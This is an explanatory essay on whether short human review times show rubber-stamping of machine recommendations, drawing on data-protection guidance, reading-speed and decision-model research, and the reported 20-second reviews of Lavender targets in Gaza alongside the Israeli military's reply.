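# Review time per machine recommendation as an indicator of rubber-stamping

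## What review time measures and why it is read as a sign of rubber-stamping

Many organisations use software that recommends decisions but require a person to approve each one before it takes effect. For example, a fraud model flags an insurance claim or a recruitment tool scores a job applicant, and an employee accepts or rejects the result. Review time, or decision latency, is how long a person spends on one recommendation before deciding. When it is only a few seconds, observers often conclude that the person rubber-stamped the recommendation and that the machine in effect made the decision. The best-known figure is the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer reported for Lavender, a system used by the Israeli military in Gaza. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about finding signs of lost human control over AI in public sources, treats approvals that short as cases where a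 human is present but does not oversee the system.

### Terms

A recommendation here is any machine output that a person must accept, change or reject, such as a score, a match, a flag or a drafted decision. Review is whatever the person does between receiving the recommendation and deciding, however little that is. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without an examination that could have led to its rejection. A clerk who approves a hundred recommendations unread has rubber-stamped them even if they are all correct. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process in which people serve as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism.

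Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, separates two kinds of error that result: failing to act because the system gave no alert, and following wrong advice despite visible contrary evidence. Overreliance is accepting a wrong machine recommendation, so identifying it requires knowing the right answer. A reviewer can overrely even after an hour of careful reading, and can rubber-stamp for years without overrelying if the machine is always right. Review time is evidence about rubber-stamping, but it does not by itself measure how many wrong recommendations reviewers accepted.

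Alongside review time, observers often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure only as a reason to ask questions, which seems right, since either a good tool or inattentive officers would produce it.

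*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human control of software-writing AI, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. This inference holds only over many decisions. If a machine errs at random in 1% of cases, there is about a 60% chance that 50 items will contain no errors. Perfect agreement over 1,000 items is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, unless nobody could spot the errors from the screen.

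### What a real examination needs

European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", so regulators have had to work out what a person must contribute for a decision not to count as solely automated. Under the EU's guidelines, which the Spanish data protection authority quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. So the reviewer needs evidence beyond the recommendation and has to examine the case in a way that could change the outcome.

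Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the requirement down differently. On their account an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task;
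- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

Time bears most directly on epistemic access. A reviewer who has no time to open the file or telephone the applicant knows only what is in the recommendation. Time does much less for causal power, the ability to change the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Client advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or forbade this. An adviser in such an office could have studied a file for half an hour without changing the classification.

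A reviewer can also spot an error quickly but not know how to correct it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in it, so more review time would not help.

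Intentions are less directly connected with time, because they can lead reviewers to cut a review short even when nobody else has limited it. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data with welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and issued debt notices based on the discrepancies. Staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override a notice, but management's targets favoured the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Hiring more staff under the same targets might have increased the number of notices without leading to more checking.

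Arguments about review time often confuse the time a reviewer has with the time a reviewer takes. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, warns that review degrades into a formality when reviewers are overloaded or when the machine's output is sufficiently fluent. Overloaded reviewers lack time, but a reviewer with plenty of time may still approve fluent, plausible output after ten seconds.

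### The argument from seconds

Stated as premises, the reasoning behind most uses of review time is short:

1. A check that could have led to rejection takes at least a certain time.
2. The reviewer took less than that.
3. So no such check took place.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is secure where the premises are. The Spanish authority gives a nearly ideal example, in which a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. The argument requires no theory of good judgement, only a minimum feasible time, which is the shortest time in which a person could physically carry out a stated check. Here the check is reading the reports. In an eight-hour day, this reviewer has nearly five minutes per report. That is far too short to read 100 pages but could be ample for another task, so review time means little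 unless the check is specified.

The time needed for a real check depends on the task and the kind of error. The EDPS compares two tasks using the same photograph. Confirming that the image shows a person driving, as the machine has classified it, takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an infraction. The AP gives the example of an algorithm that reads a misplaced comma as an exceptionally high amount and flags fraud, where a human assessor would quickly recognise a typing mistake. A two-second look can be enough to catch that error but not a subtler one. Reviewers may also have done part of the work before the recorded review time began, by reading the file the day before or relying on a colleague who had. The AP holds that less time makes human intervention less meaningful, but that no ideal unit of time exists because the time needed depends on context.

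The time needed for "a real check" is also ambiguous. A critic may mean the time an adequate examination would take, which is a matter of judgement, and then argue as though it were the minimum feasible time, which is closer to a matter of fact. If an adequate review of a benefits claim takes twenty minutes and the reviewer took four, the review was probably poor, but that does not show that it could not have led to a refusal.

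The second premise can fail because the figure is wrong, or because it is right on average but wrong for the case at hand. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example of the second problem in *Meaningful human involvement*, its findings on automated recruitment. A hiring tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections. An average review time over all the candidates would hide the difference between how carefully the manager reviewed the green candidates and the red ones.

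Even a sound version of the argument shows only that the reviewer did not make the check described in the first premise. The reviewer may still have made a smaller one, such as confirming a single fact. A long review time does not show that anyone examined anything, since people leave files open while they do other things. In a weaker, statistical version of the argument, a short time only makes a check less likely, and this version requires a rough estimate of how long careful and careless reviewers usually take.

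### Where the figures come from

Review times such as "20 seconds" or "two minutes" can have five quite different origins, but people quote them all the same way.

- A participant's estimate comes from someone who did the work or watched it. This person can often describe what happened during those seconds, which no other source does as well. But memory rounds, and it may be unclear whether the estimate is for a typical item or an unusually quick one.
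- An average implied by throughput comes from dividing. Throughput is the number of recommendations that a person or team decides per hour or day, and anyone who knows it and the size of the staff can work out a mean. The mean is only as good as the assumptions about who was reviewing and for how long.
- An employer's target, or handling-time target, is the time per item that management sets or expects. It is evidence of what the organisation wanted. Workers may beat it, miss it or save time on easy items to spend on hard ones.
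- A software log records the interval between two events, usually the opening of an item and the click that closes it. It is exact about the interval and silent about what the person did in it. Approving items in a batch can produce intervals near zero even if someone read them all beforehand.
- A laboratory measurement comes from an experiment in which the researchers know the correct answers, so they can relate time to mistakes, which the other sources seldom allow. The price is an artificial setting, often with lower stakes.

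The second of these calls for a formula, because so many published figures depend on it:

implied review time = (reviewers × hours × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ items decided

Suppose four reviewers work eight-hour shifts, spend three quarters of that time on reviews and decide 2,880 items in a day. Their combined review time is 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, which gives an average of 30 seconds per item. If meetings and other duties leave only half of each shift for reviewing, the average falls to 20 seconds. If the original hours hold but every item needs two separate approvals, each approval gets 15 seconds. An outsider who guesses these inputs can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

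The result is also a mean, so it has the weakness already seen in the recruitment case. The four reviewers would average 30 seconds per item if they spent 30 seconds on everything, but also if they passed nine items in ten after 10 seconds and spent three and a half minutes on the tenth. The second pattern might be sensible triage, or it might be rubber-stamping for nine people out of ten, depending on how the reviewers chose which items to spend longer on.

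### Why policymakers care

Whether a reviewer merely rubber-stamped a decision can determine which legal rules apply. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant decisions of this kind are subject to restrictions and safeguards. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what such involvement requires, including discretion to alter the decision, suitable training and attention to the relevant data, but the list does not specify a review time. The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and does not accept occasional spot checks.

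An investigator therefore has to answer a legal question that has no set threshold, and a record of approval does little to answer it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a recorded human review may be weak evidence that an organisation could have detected or stopped a harm, and calls the arrangement "fictional human oversight". Review time is attractive mainly because outsiders can sometimes obtain it, whereas they can rarely observe attention or competence.

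There is also a larger dispute about whether human review works even when people take it seriously. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. One of the two flaws Green finds in these policies is that they lack empirical support, since most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions did depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain defendants recommended for release. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

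The second flaw is that, if oversight does not work, requiring it gives false reassurance about faulty algorithms and shifts the blame from the agencies and vendors who chose them to the front-line employee who approved the recommendation.

If Green is right, a long review time is much less reassuring than people tend to assume, because a reviewer can have ample time and full authority and still be bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones. But some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues, who discuss Green's critique, describe the research as mixed and point to other cases where operators caught a machine's mistakes. Still, it is hard to defend requiring human review without checking whether it works in the setting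 at hand.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight is effective, and to win approval after public review. The AP more modestly recommends that organisations test the process with real assessors before launch to find out, among other things, how much time an assessor needs. Few of the organisations whose review times have become public seem to have published such a figure, so their critics have to supply one themselves.

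## What can be inferred from a short review time

A short review time is most informative when it is below the minimum time a check requires, because the reviewer then cannot have done the check. Usually the evidence is less conclusive. A reviewer who took 20 seconds, for example, had time for some checks but not others. The inference then depends on how people trade speed against accuracy and how often genuine reviews are just as quick.

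### The minimum feasible time

Some checks consist of reading, and researchers have measured how fast people read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most adults between 175 and 300.

The average reader needs a little over six minutes to read a claims file of 1,500 words, or about three full pages, and someone who reads 300 words per minute needs five. Some people read faster, so a critic who wants to show that nobody could have read the file in the recorded time has to use a speed that no reader exceeds. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research on speed reading and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Brysbaert credits it with explaining why people cannot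 read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. At that speed the file takes 90 seconds. Even this is generous to the reviewer, since *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension at 800 words per minute at most. Readers reached that speed in a laboratory that showed them the words one after another at the same point, so they did not have to move their eyes.

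A reviewer who approved the claim after 20 seconds had not read the file in that time. An average reader gets through about 80 words in 20 seconds, and a reader at the ceiling of 1,000 words per minute gets through 333. Either could have read a short summary. The Spanish data protection authority gives the example of a reviewer who must get through 21 pages a minute. At 300 words a page, that is 6,300 words per minute, more than six times the ceiling.

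Real checking is probably slower than these speeds suggest. Most participants in Brysbaert's studies were university students reading ordinary prose in their own language, and Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text for facts, which are closer to what a reviewer does. But the 90-second floor applies only to reading the whole file, and a reviewer may not need to do that. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 650 words per minute for scanning a text for particular words, and someone who knows where the date of birth is on a form can check it in a couple of seconds.

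Any decision also takes a minimum amount of time. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) gives the usual assumption that a genuine response takes at least 0.1 to 0.15 seconds, because the nervous system needs that long to register a stimulus and move a finger. If a log shows an approval 0.05 seconds after the item opened, the person was not responding to that item, and either they had already decided or the software recorded a batch of approvals.

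### Why faster decisions tend to be less accurate

If a review time is short but long enough for a check, the reviewer may still have checked the recommendation, though a good check may be less likely. Faster decisions tend to be less accurate, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it in animals from insects to primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that a more accurate response needs more information, which takes longer to gather.

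This claim is about the same person hurrying at the same task. When two reviewers are compared, the quicker one is not necessarily worse and may be better at the work, so neither speed nor accuracy alone measures a person's ability.

A change that speeds people up does not always make them less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants whose AI assistance was built around a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, against 48.5 seconds for those whose assistance was built around hypotheses. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But the group that received recommendations applied a laxer standard than a control group, meaning they needed less evidence before giving a positive answer. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would have missed this, and it could matter a great deal where a wrong "yes" does more harm than a wrong "no".

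### Three ways to approve quickly

The drift-diffusion model is a standard mathematical account of how people choose between two options. It is one of the evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. For a review, the model can be pictured as a point moving between two lines, with "approve" at the top and "reject" at the bottom. Evidence for the recommendation pushes the point up, evidence against it pushes the point down, and noise moves it randomly in either direction. When the point reaches a line, the person makes that decision.

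Three quantities govern the process, in the terms that Myers and colleagues use:

- The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence carries the point towards the correct line. It is high when the case is clear or the reviewer is good at reading it.
- The boundary separation, or decision threshold, is the distance between the lines. A cautious person sets them far apart, which takes more time but makes it less likely that a few random jolts will settle the matter.
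- The starting point is where the process begins. If it is nearer to "approve", the reviewer needs less evidence to approve than to reject.

A further term, non-decision time, covers seeing the item and pressing the button.

A fast approval can therefore have at least three causes: strong evidence, a low threshold, or a starting point already close to "approve". The formulas show how different these are. Let v be the drift rate (negative if the recommendation is faulty), a the distance between the lines and x the distance from the "reject" line to the starting point. With the noise set to 1 and non-decision time left out:

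probability of approving = (1 − e^(−2vx)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

mean decision time = (a × probability of approving − x) ÷ v

The table applies them to four imaginary reviewers. Nine in ten recommendations they receive are sound, and the time scale is chosen so that three of the reviewers average 10 seconds per recommendation.

| Reviewer | Drift rate | Distance between lines | Starting point (0 = reject, 1 = approve) | Mean time | Sound items approved | Faulty items approved |
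|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 s | 88% | 12% |
| Well-informed | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 s | 98% | 2% |
| Hasty | 1 | 1.51 | 0.5 | 10 s | 82% | 18% |
| Trusting | 1 | 2 | 0.743 | 10 s | 97% | 35% |

The well-informed, hasty and trusting reviewers have the same mean time, but the trusting one approves faulty recommendations about 19 times as often as the well-informed one. Their override rates are also close, at 11% for the well-informed reviewer and 10% for the trusting one, so an auditor with only mean times and override rates could hardly tell these two apart.

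The error rate and the full distribution of times, split by decision, can distinguish the well-informed reviewer from the trusting one. Measuring the error rate requires knowing which recommendations were faulty. On average, the well-informed reviewer takes 10 seconds to approve or reject, whereas the trusting reviewer takes about 9 seconds to approve and more than twice as long to reject. The fastest decisions are especially useful because, as *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions* notes, moving the starting point affects them more than changing how the person interprets each piece of evidence does. Researchers fit the model to data by finding the parameter values that best reproduce both the error rates and the spread of times.

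Rejections can be slow for reasons other than a reviewer's leaning towards approval. Rejecting may require a written reason, which adds time after the decision. Mixing different kinds of item can also distort the pattern. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* describes a case in which correct and wrong responses take equally long within each of two groups of trials, but the wrong ones look slower when the groups are combined, because more of the errors come from the slower group. An auditor should separate routine items from difficult ones before comparing times.

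### What the model reveals about accepting advice

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, used a related model to study how people accept or reject advice. In each of two experiments, 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other people, and was right about two thirds of the time. In the first experiment participants agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice. They also needed less evidence to agree than to disagree.

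So these participants leaned towards approval but still examined the images, since otherwise they would have accepted wrong advice as often as right advice. They were also slightly more cautious with the AI, taking 90 milliseconds longer over its advice than over human advice, but their general preference for agreeing was 5 to 30 times as large as this effect. They were lay people prompted to hurry, so the percentages should not be applied to radiologists.

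Leaning towards approval can even be the right policy. According to the mathematical analysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. The trusting reviewer in the table is a problem mainly if faulty approvals do serious harm, or if the organisation has told the public that its reviewers approach each case with an open mind.

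Even when a short review time reflects strong evidence, some of that evidence may come from the machine's recommendation. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, describe experiments in which people judged whether two aircraft were on course to come too close, with or without an automated recommendation. The advice could speed up the accumulation of evidence for the recommended answer or slow down the accumulation of evidence against it. Participants relied mostly on the slowing when the aid was no better than they were, and began to treat its advice as positive evidence when it was more reliable. A reviewer who treats a recommendation as positive evidence could approve it quickly and confidently without having learned much from the case itself.

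These models should not be applied too literally to office work. Researchers developed the drift-diffusion model for decisions that take less than about 1.5 seconds, though some now use it for slower ones. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists the model's assumptions, including a single stage of processing and parameters that stay constant over time. A caseworker who reads a letter, checks a database and then telephones the applicant goes through several stages and may become more or less cautious between them. For reviews of that length, the model explains well why a mean time is ambiguous, but it is not suited to measuring a particular reviewer's threshold.

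### How test designers detect guessing

Educational researchers have a well-developed method for a very similar problem. Computer-based tests record how long each person spends on each question, and researchers call an answer a rapid guess if it arrives too quickly for the person to have read the question and worked anything out. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, reports that very short response times indicate disengagement in both high-stakes and low-stakes tests. Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios (2021), in *Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort*, note that in some cases more than 15% of middle-school pupils made so little effort that the validity of their scores was in doubt.

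The method assumes that the recorded times are a mixture. *Testing the within-state distribution in mixture models* describes a model that Schnipke and Scrams proposed in 1997, with one state for rapid guessing and another for trying to solve the question. Each state has its own distribution of times. On a long question, for example, guesses might form a narrow peak at around 3 seconds and attempts to solve it a broad one at around 45 seconds. The distributions overlap because some guessers are slow and some solvers are very quick.

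The researcher then chooses a cut-off between the peaks, say 8 seconds, and classes any faster answer as a rapid guess. The researcher can use the same cut-off for every question, adjust it for the amount of reading, pick it by eye from a graph of the times, or calculate it from the mixture model. Wise and Kong (2005) used such cut-offs to give each test-taker an effort score, the share of questions on which the person took longer than the cut-off.

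A further check on accuracy makes the inference convincing. If the answers below the cut-off are guesses, they should be right no more often than chance, which is about 25% on a question with four equally attractive options. If the cut-off is 8 seconds and answers faster than that are right 70% of the time, most of them were not guesses, and the cut-off is too high. Some experimenters use accuracy to set the cut-off. *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?* used a task with two possible answers and set each participant's cut-off at the point below which accuracy fell to 50%.

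### The equivalent check for machine recommendations

People who cite review times almost never check the accuracy of the fast decisions, and the check must be adjusted for recommendations. It can expose guessing on a four-option question because guesses are usually wrong, but a reviewer who blindly approves the output of a machine with 95% accuracy will also be right 95% of the time. High accuracy among fast approvals therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer assessed the recommendations.

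The error rate among fast approvals should be compared with the error rate of the machine alone. Suppose that reviewers approve 2,000 recommendations in under 10 seconds each and that the machine errs in 5% of cases like these. If the reviewers approved without looking, about 100 of the fast approvals should be faulty. If an audit finds 98, the quick reviews filtered out almost none of the errors. If it finds 20, the reviewers were checking well enough to keep most of the faulty recommendations out of the fast group, either by rejecting them or by taking longer when something looked odd.

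To run this check, an organisation needs to know which recommendations were faulty, and the reviewer must have been able to see the fault. The organisation also has to compare cases of similar difficulty. Machines tend to do better on easy cases, and reviewers tend to approve those faster, so the fast approvals might contain few errors even if nobody had looked at them. The check also needs enough errors. A machine that errs once in a thousand cases would produce only about two faulty items among 2,000 fast approvals, far too few to tell whether the reviewers were paying attention or the result was due to chance.

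Planting known errors in the queue solves several of these problems. The organisation knows the right answer, decides how many errors there are and can make them comparable with ordinary items. It can then calculate how often reviewers accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, the two rates that *Beyond AI advice* uses in its model. A large gap between the rates means that reviewers can tell correct advice from wrong advice. If both rates are close to 100%, reviewers are accepting almost everything. The planted errors have to look natural, or reviewers will learn to spot them instead of real errors. In a live system, someone must also stop a planted error from taking effect if a reviewer approves it.

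Some decisions have no known correct answer, such as whether a borderline post is hateful or a suspect is dangerous enough to detain. An organisation can still plant clear errors, such as a file attached to the wrong person. That would test whether reviewers look at all, but not whether they judge hard cases well.

Reviewers are also more tempted to approve blindly when a machine is very accurate. *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?* points out that when one answer is far more likely than the other, a person can do best by guessing it at once. Reviewers of a machine that is nearly always right are in this position, so an organisation should expect some rapid approval even from otherwise conscientious reviewers.

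### How much a short time should change one's mind

When no accuracy data exist, a short review time is still evidence of rubber-stamping, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. In an invented example, an investigator who has not yet seen any times thinks that a reviewer rubber-stamped half of 1,000 recommendations and genuinely examined the other half. In this example, 90% of rubber-stamped reviews and 20% of genuine ones finish within 20 seconds.

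Then 450 of the 500 rubber-stamped reviews are short, and so are 100 of the 500 genuine ones. The probability that a given short review was rubber-stamped is therefore 82% (450 of 550). If only 1% of genuine reviews are that short, there are 5 of them instead of 100, and the probability rises to 99%.

The probability that a short review was a rubber stamp depends on how often genuine reviews are equally short. An investigator who knows only that rubber-stamping is fast cannot tell whether that probability is 82% or 99%. It reaches 100% when the review took less than the minimum time a genuine review would need. In other cases, someone has to estimate how often genuine reviews are that short, for instance by timing careful reviewers on a sample of the same items.

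The inference also depends on how common the investigator assumed rubber-stamping was before seeing the review times. If the investigator had assumed that only 10% of the recommendations were rubber-stamped, a short time would raise the probability of rubber-stamping to 33% when 20% of genuine reviews are short, and to 91% when 1% are. A long time makes rubber-stamping less likely but does not rule it out. In the original example, 50 rubber-stamped and 400 genuine reviews take more than 20 seconds, so 11% of the long reviews are rubber-stamped.

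Further short reviews by the same person usually add less evidence than the first, because the reviews are not independent. If they were, a second short review would raise the probability of rubber-stamping from 82% to 95%, and ten would make it nearly certain. But if the reviewer has a queue of simple cases, all of the genuine reviews will be short for the same reason, and the tenth short time adds little to the first.

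### What else makes a review look short or long

A review can be short for several ordinary reasons that don't affect its quality. The most common is that the case was easy. Radiologists, for example, read easy cases faster. Expertise also shortens reviews, since an experienced reviewer may recognise in two seconds what a novice has to work out. *Identifying Ability and Nonability Groups* found this pattern in a test of spotting linguistic errors, where people who knew the relevant rule could identify the error and people who didn't know it gained nothing from spending longer.

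A reviewer may also have done the thinking before the recommendation appeared. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, participants first made their own diagnosis and then heard an AI's recommendation. Their final decision took 2.7 seconds on average when the AI confirmed their diagnosis and 6.0 seconds when it contradicted it. A log that started at the AI's recommendation would make the quicker decisions look careless, although the participants had already considered the question. Reviewers can also check after approving, as programmers do when they accept suggested code and verify it later. That is harmless if the approval is easy to undo, but not if it sends a letter or launches a weapon.

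Sometimes the decision affects how long the review takes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which people revised their estimates after seeing an AI recommendation, found that those who took longer after the advice were more likely to revise, and revised by more. But it warns against a causal reading, because part of the extra time went on deciding how far to move a slider. If an employer saw the same pattern among its reviewers, that would not by itself show that slower review leads to more corrections, because some of the extra time is spent making them. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found that people who overrely more on AI are quicker on average, but a quick person does not necessarily overrely.

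Batch approval can leave intervals near zero in the log even after careful reading, while idle time makes intervals longer without any additional reading. Someone who approves nine items in 3 seconds each and leaves the tenth open over a half-hour lunch break has a mean review time of about three minutes. The median is 3 seconds, which is a much better indication of how long the person spent on most items.

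Changes in the mix of cases can mislead in the same way. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each easy case and 100 seconds on each hard one. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 60 seconds. If the share of easy cases rises to three quarters, the mean falls to 40 seconds, and someone looking at the trend could conclude that the reviewer had become less careful, even though the time spent on each kind of case had not changed.

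## Testimony from Gaza: twenty seconds per target

The 20-second figure comes from "B.", a senior Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender and was describing his own work. The journalist Yuval Abraham published his account on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, a joint investigation with the magazine's Hebrew sister site, Local Call. B. was one of six Israeli intelligence officers Abraham interviewed, none of whom appears under a real name. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

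### What the officers described

According to the officers, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learns what known members have in common and looks for the same features in everyone else. Anyone with a high enough rating becomes a potential target.

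Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on where the military set the threshold. So 37,000 is the most people on the list at any one time, not the number the military attacked.

In earlier wars, to get authorisation to kill one person, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior Hamas member, find their address and contact details, and establish in real time when they were at home. Officers could manage this when the targets were a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, and the officers said that software took over most of this work.

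B. said that reviewers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes. Later they relied on it and checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from the voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said, adding that he did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". At another point he spoke of "just a few seconds".

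The military could bomb a man who passed this check, subject to a review of how many civilians were likely to die with him. The review could stop a strike, but it concerned the other people in the house, not whether the man was a militant. Two of the officers said the military accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that in the first week officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage", and that the limit then fell from 15 to five before rising again.

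### How a sample replaced the individual check

The officers said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. From then on, officers had to treat Lavender's classification essentially as an order, with no requirement to find out why the machine had made it or to look at the raw intelligence.

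A sample of that size gives a good estimate of the overall error rate. If the staff checked 400 people and found 360 correctly identified, the usual 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way. If the same rate held for a list of 37,000, between about 2,600 and 4,800 people were wrongly included. Only examining each person could show which ones, and the sample result became the reason for dropping that examination. Under the rule that followed, one officer said, even if you did not know that the machine was right about someone, you knew that "statistically it's fine".

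Manufacturers accept batches of bolts with a low, known share of faulty ones because they can afford the loss. A low average error rate does much less to justify a decision to kill a particular person, who either is or is not a militant.

The 90% figure also applied only to the list the staff sampled. B. said that on days without enough targets the military attacked at a lower threshold. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. If the ratings are informative, people with lower ratings should be less likely to be militants. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 people were above the original threshold and Lavender was right about 90% of them, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom it was right about 70%. Accuracy over the whole list would then be 81%, and about 7,100 people would be on it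 wrongly, compared with 3,700 if accuracy were 90% throughout.

The result of the check also depends on what the staff counted as correct. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it in the past, is a Hamas operative. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition when they checked the sample, they would have counted such people as correct identifications.

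Some officers defended the reliance on statistics. One said that it made sense to spend an officer's time on verification only when the target was a senior commander. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point about who should draw up the list, but a poor reason to drop the review, because a reviewer who can only remove names cannot add an innocent person. At worst, a vengeful reviewer would approve everybody, and the new procedure already did that for men.

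### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejected this account in a website statement, which The Washington Times (2024) quoted on the day the investigation appeared. Its full reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), opens by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact", without specifying which. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. According to the reply, military directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and require officers to assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage individually for every target. Four days after the investigation appeared, the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that every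 target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander (UPI, 2024).

The IDF's denial that it uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is hard to accept as it stands. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants, and said that officers rank the results and choose a threshold. He stressed that people make the final decisions. A database could store the ratings that such a machine produces, so the IDF's word "database" may be accurate without ruling out such a machine.

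The rest of the reply mainly covers what the directives require. It gives no review time and does not describe what analysts did in October 2023.

Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, defend the military on different grounds. They agree that the 20-second check would be alarming if accurately reported, but say it comes at "a very preliminary" point in the process. They say the intelligence officer's decision then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise the proposed target and sometimes reject it. Mimran later repeated in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* that these experts verify both the facts and the legality of an attack.

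If others separately examined Lavender's junior targets, B.'s 20 seconds were only a first filter, which can be harmless depending on what the later reviewers looked at. A lawyer who receives a name, a house and an estimate of civilian deaths can judge whether the strike is proportionate, but cannot tell that the militant's phone now belongs to his brother. Mimran and Dahan describe the formal procedure, and their evidence for a separate examination comes partly from the military's statements about the Gospel, a different system that recommends buildings. They give no figures on how often a target room rejected a person Lavender had marked. According to +972 Magazine, B. himself served in a "target operation room", though this may not be the kind of room they mean.

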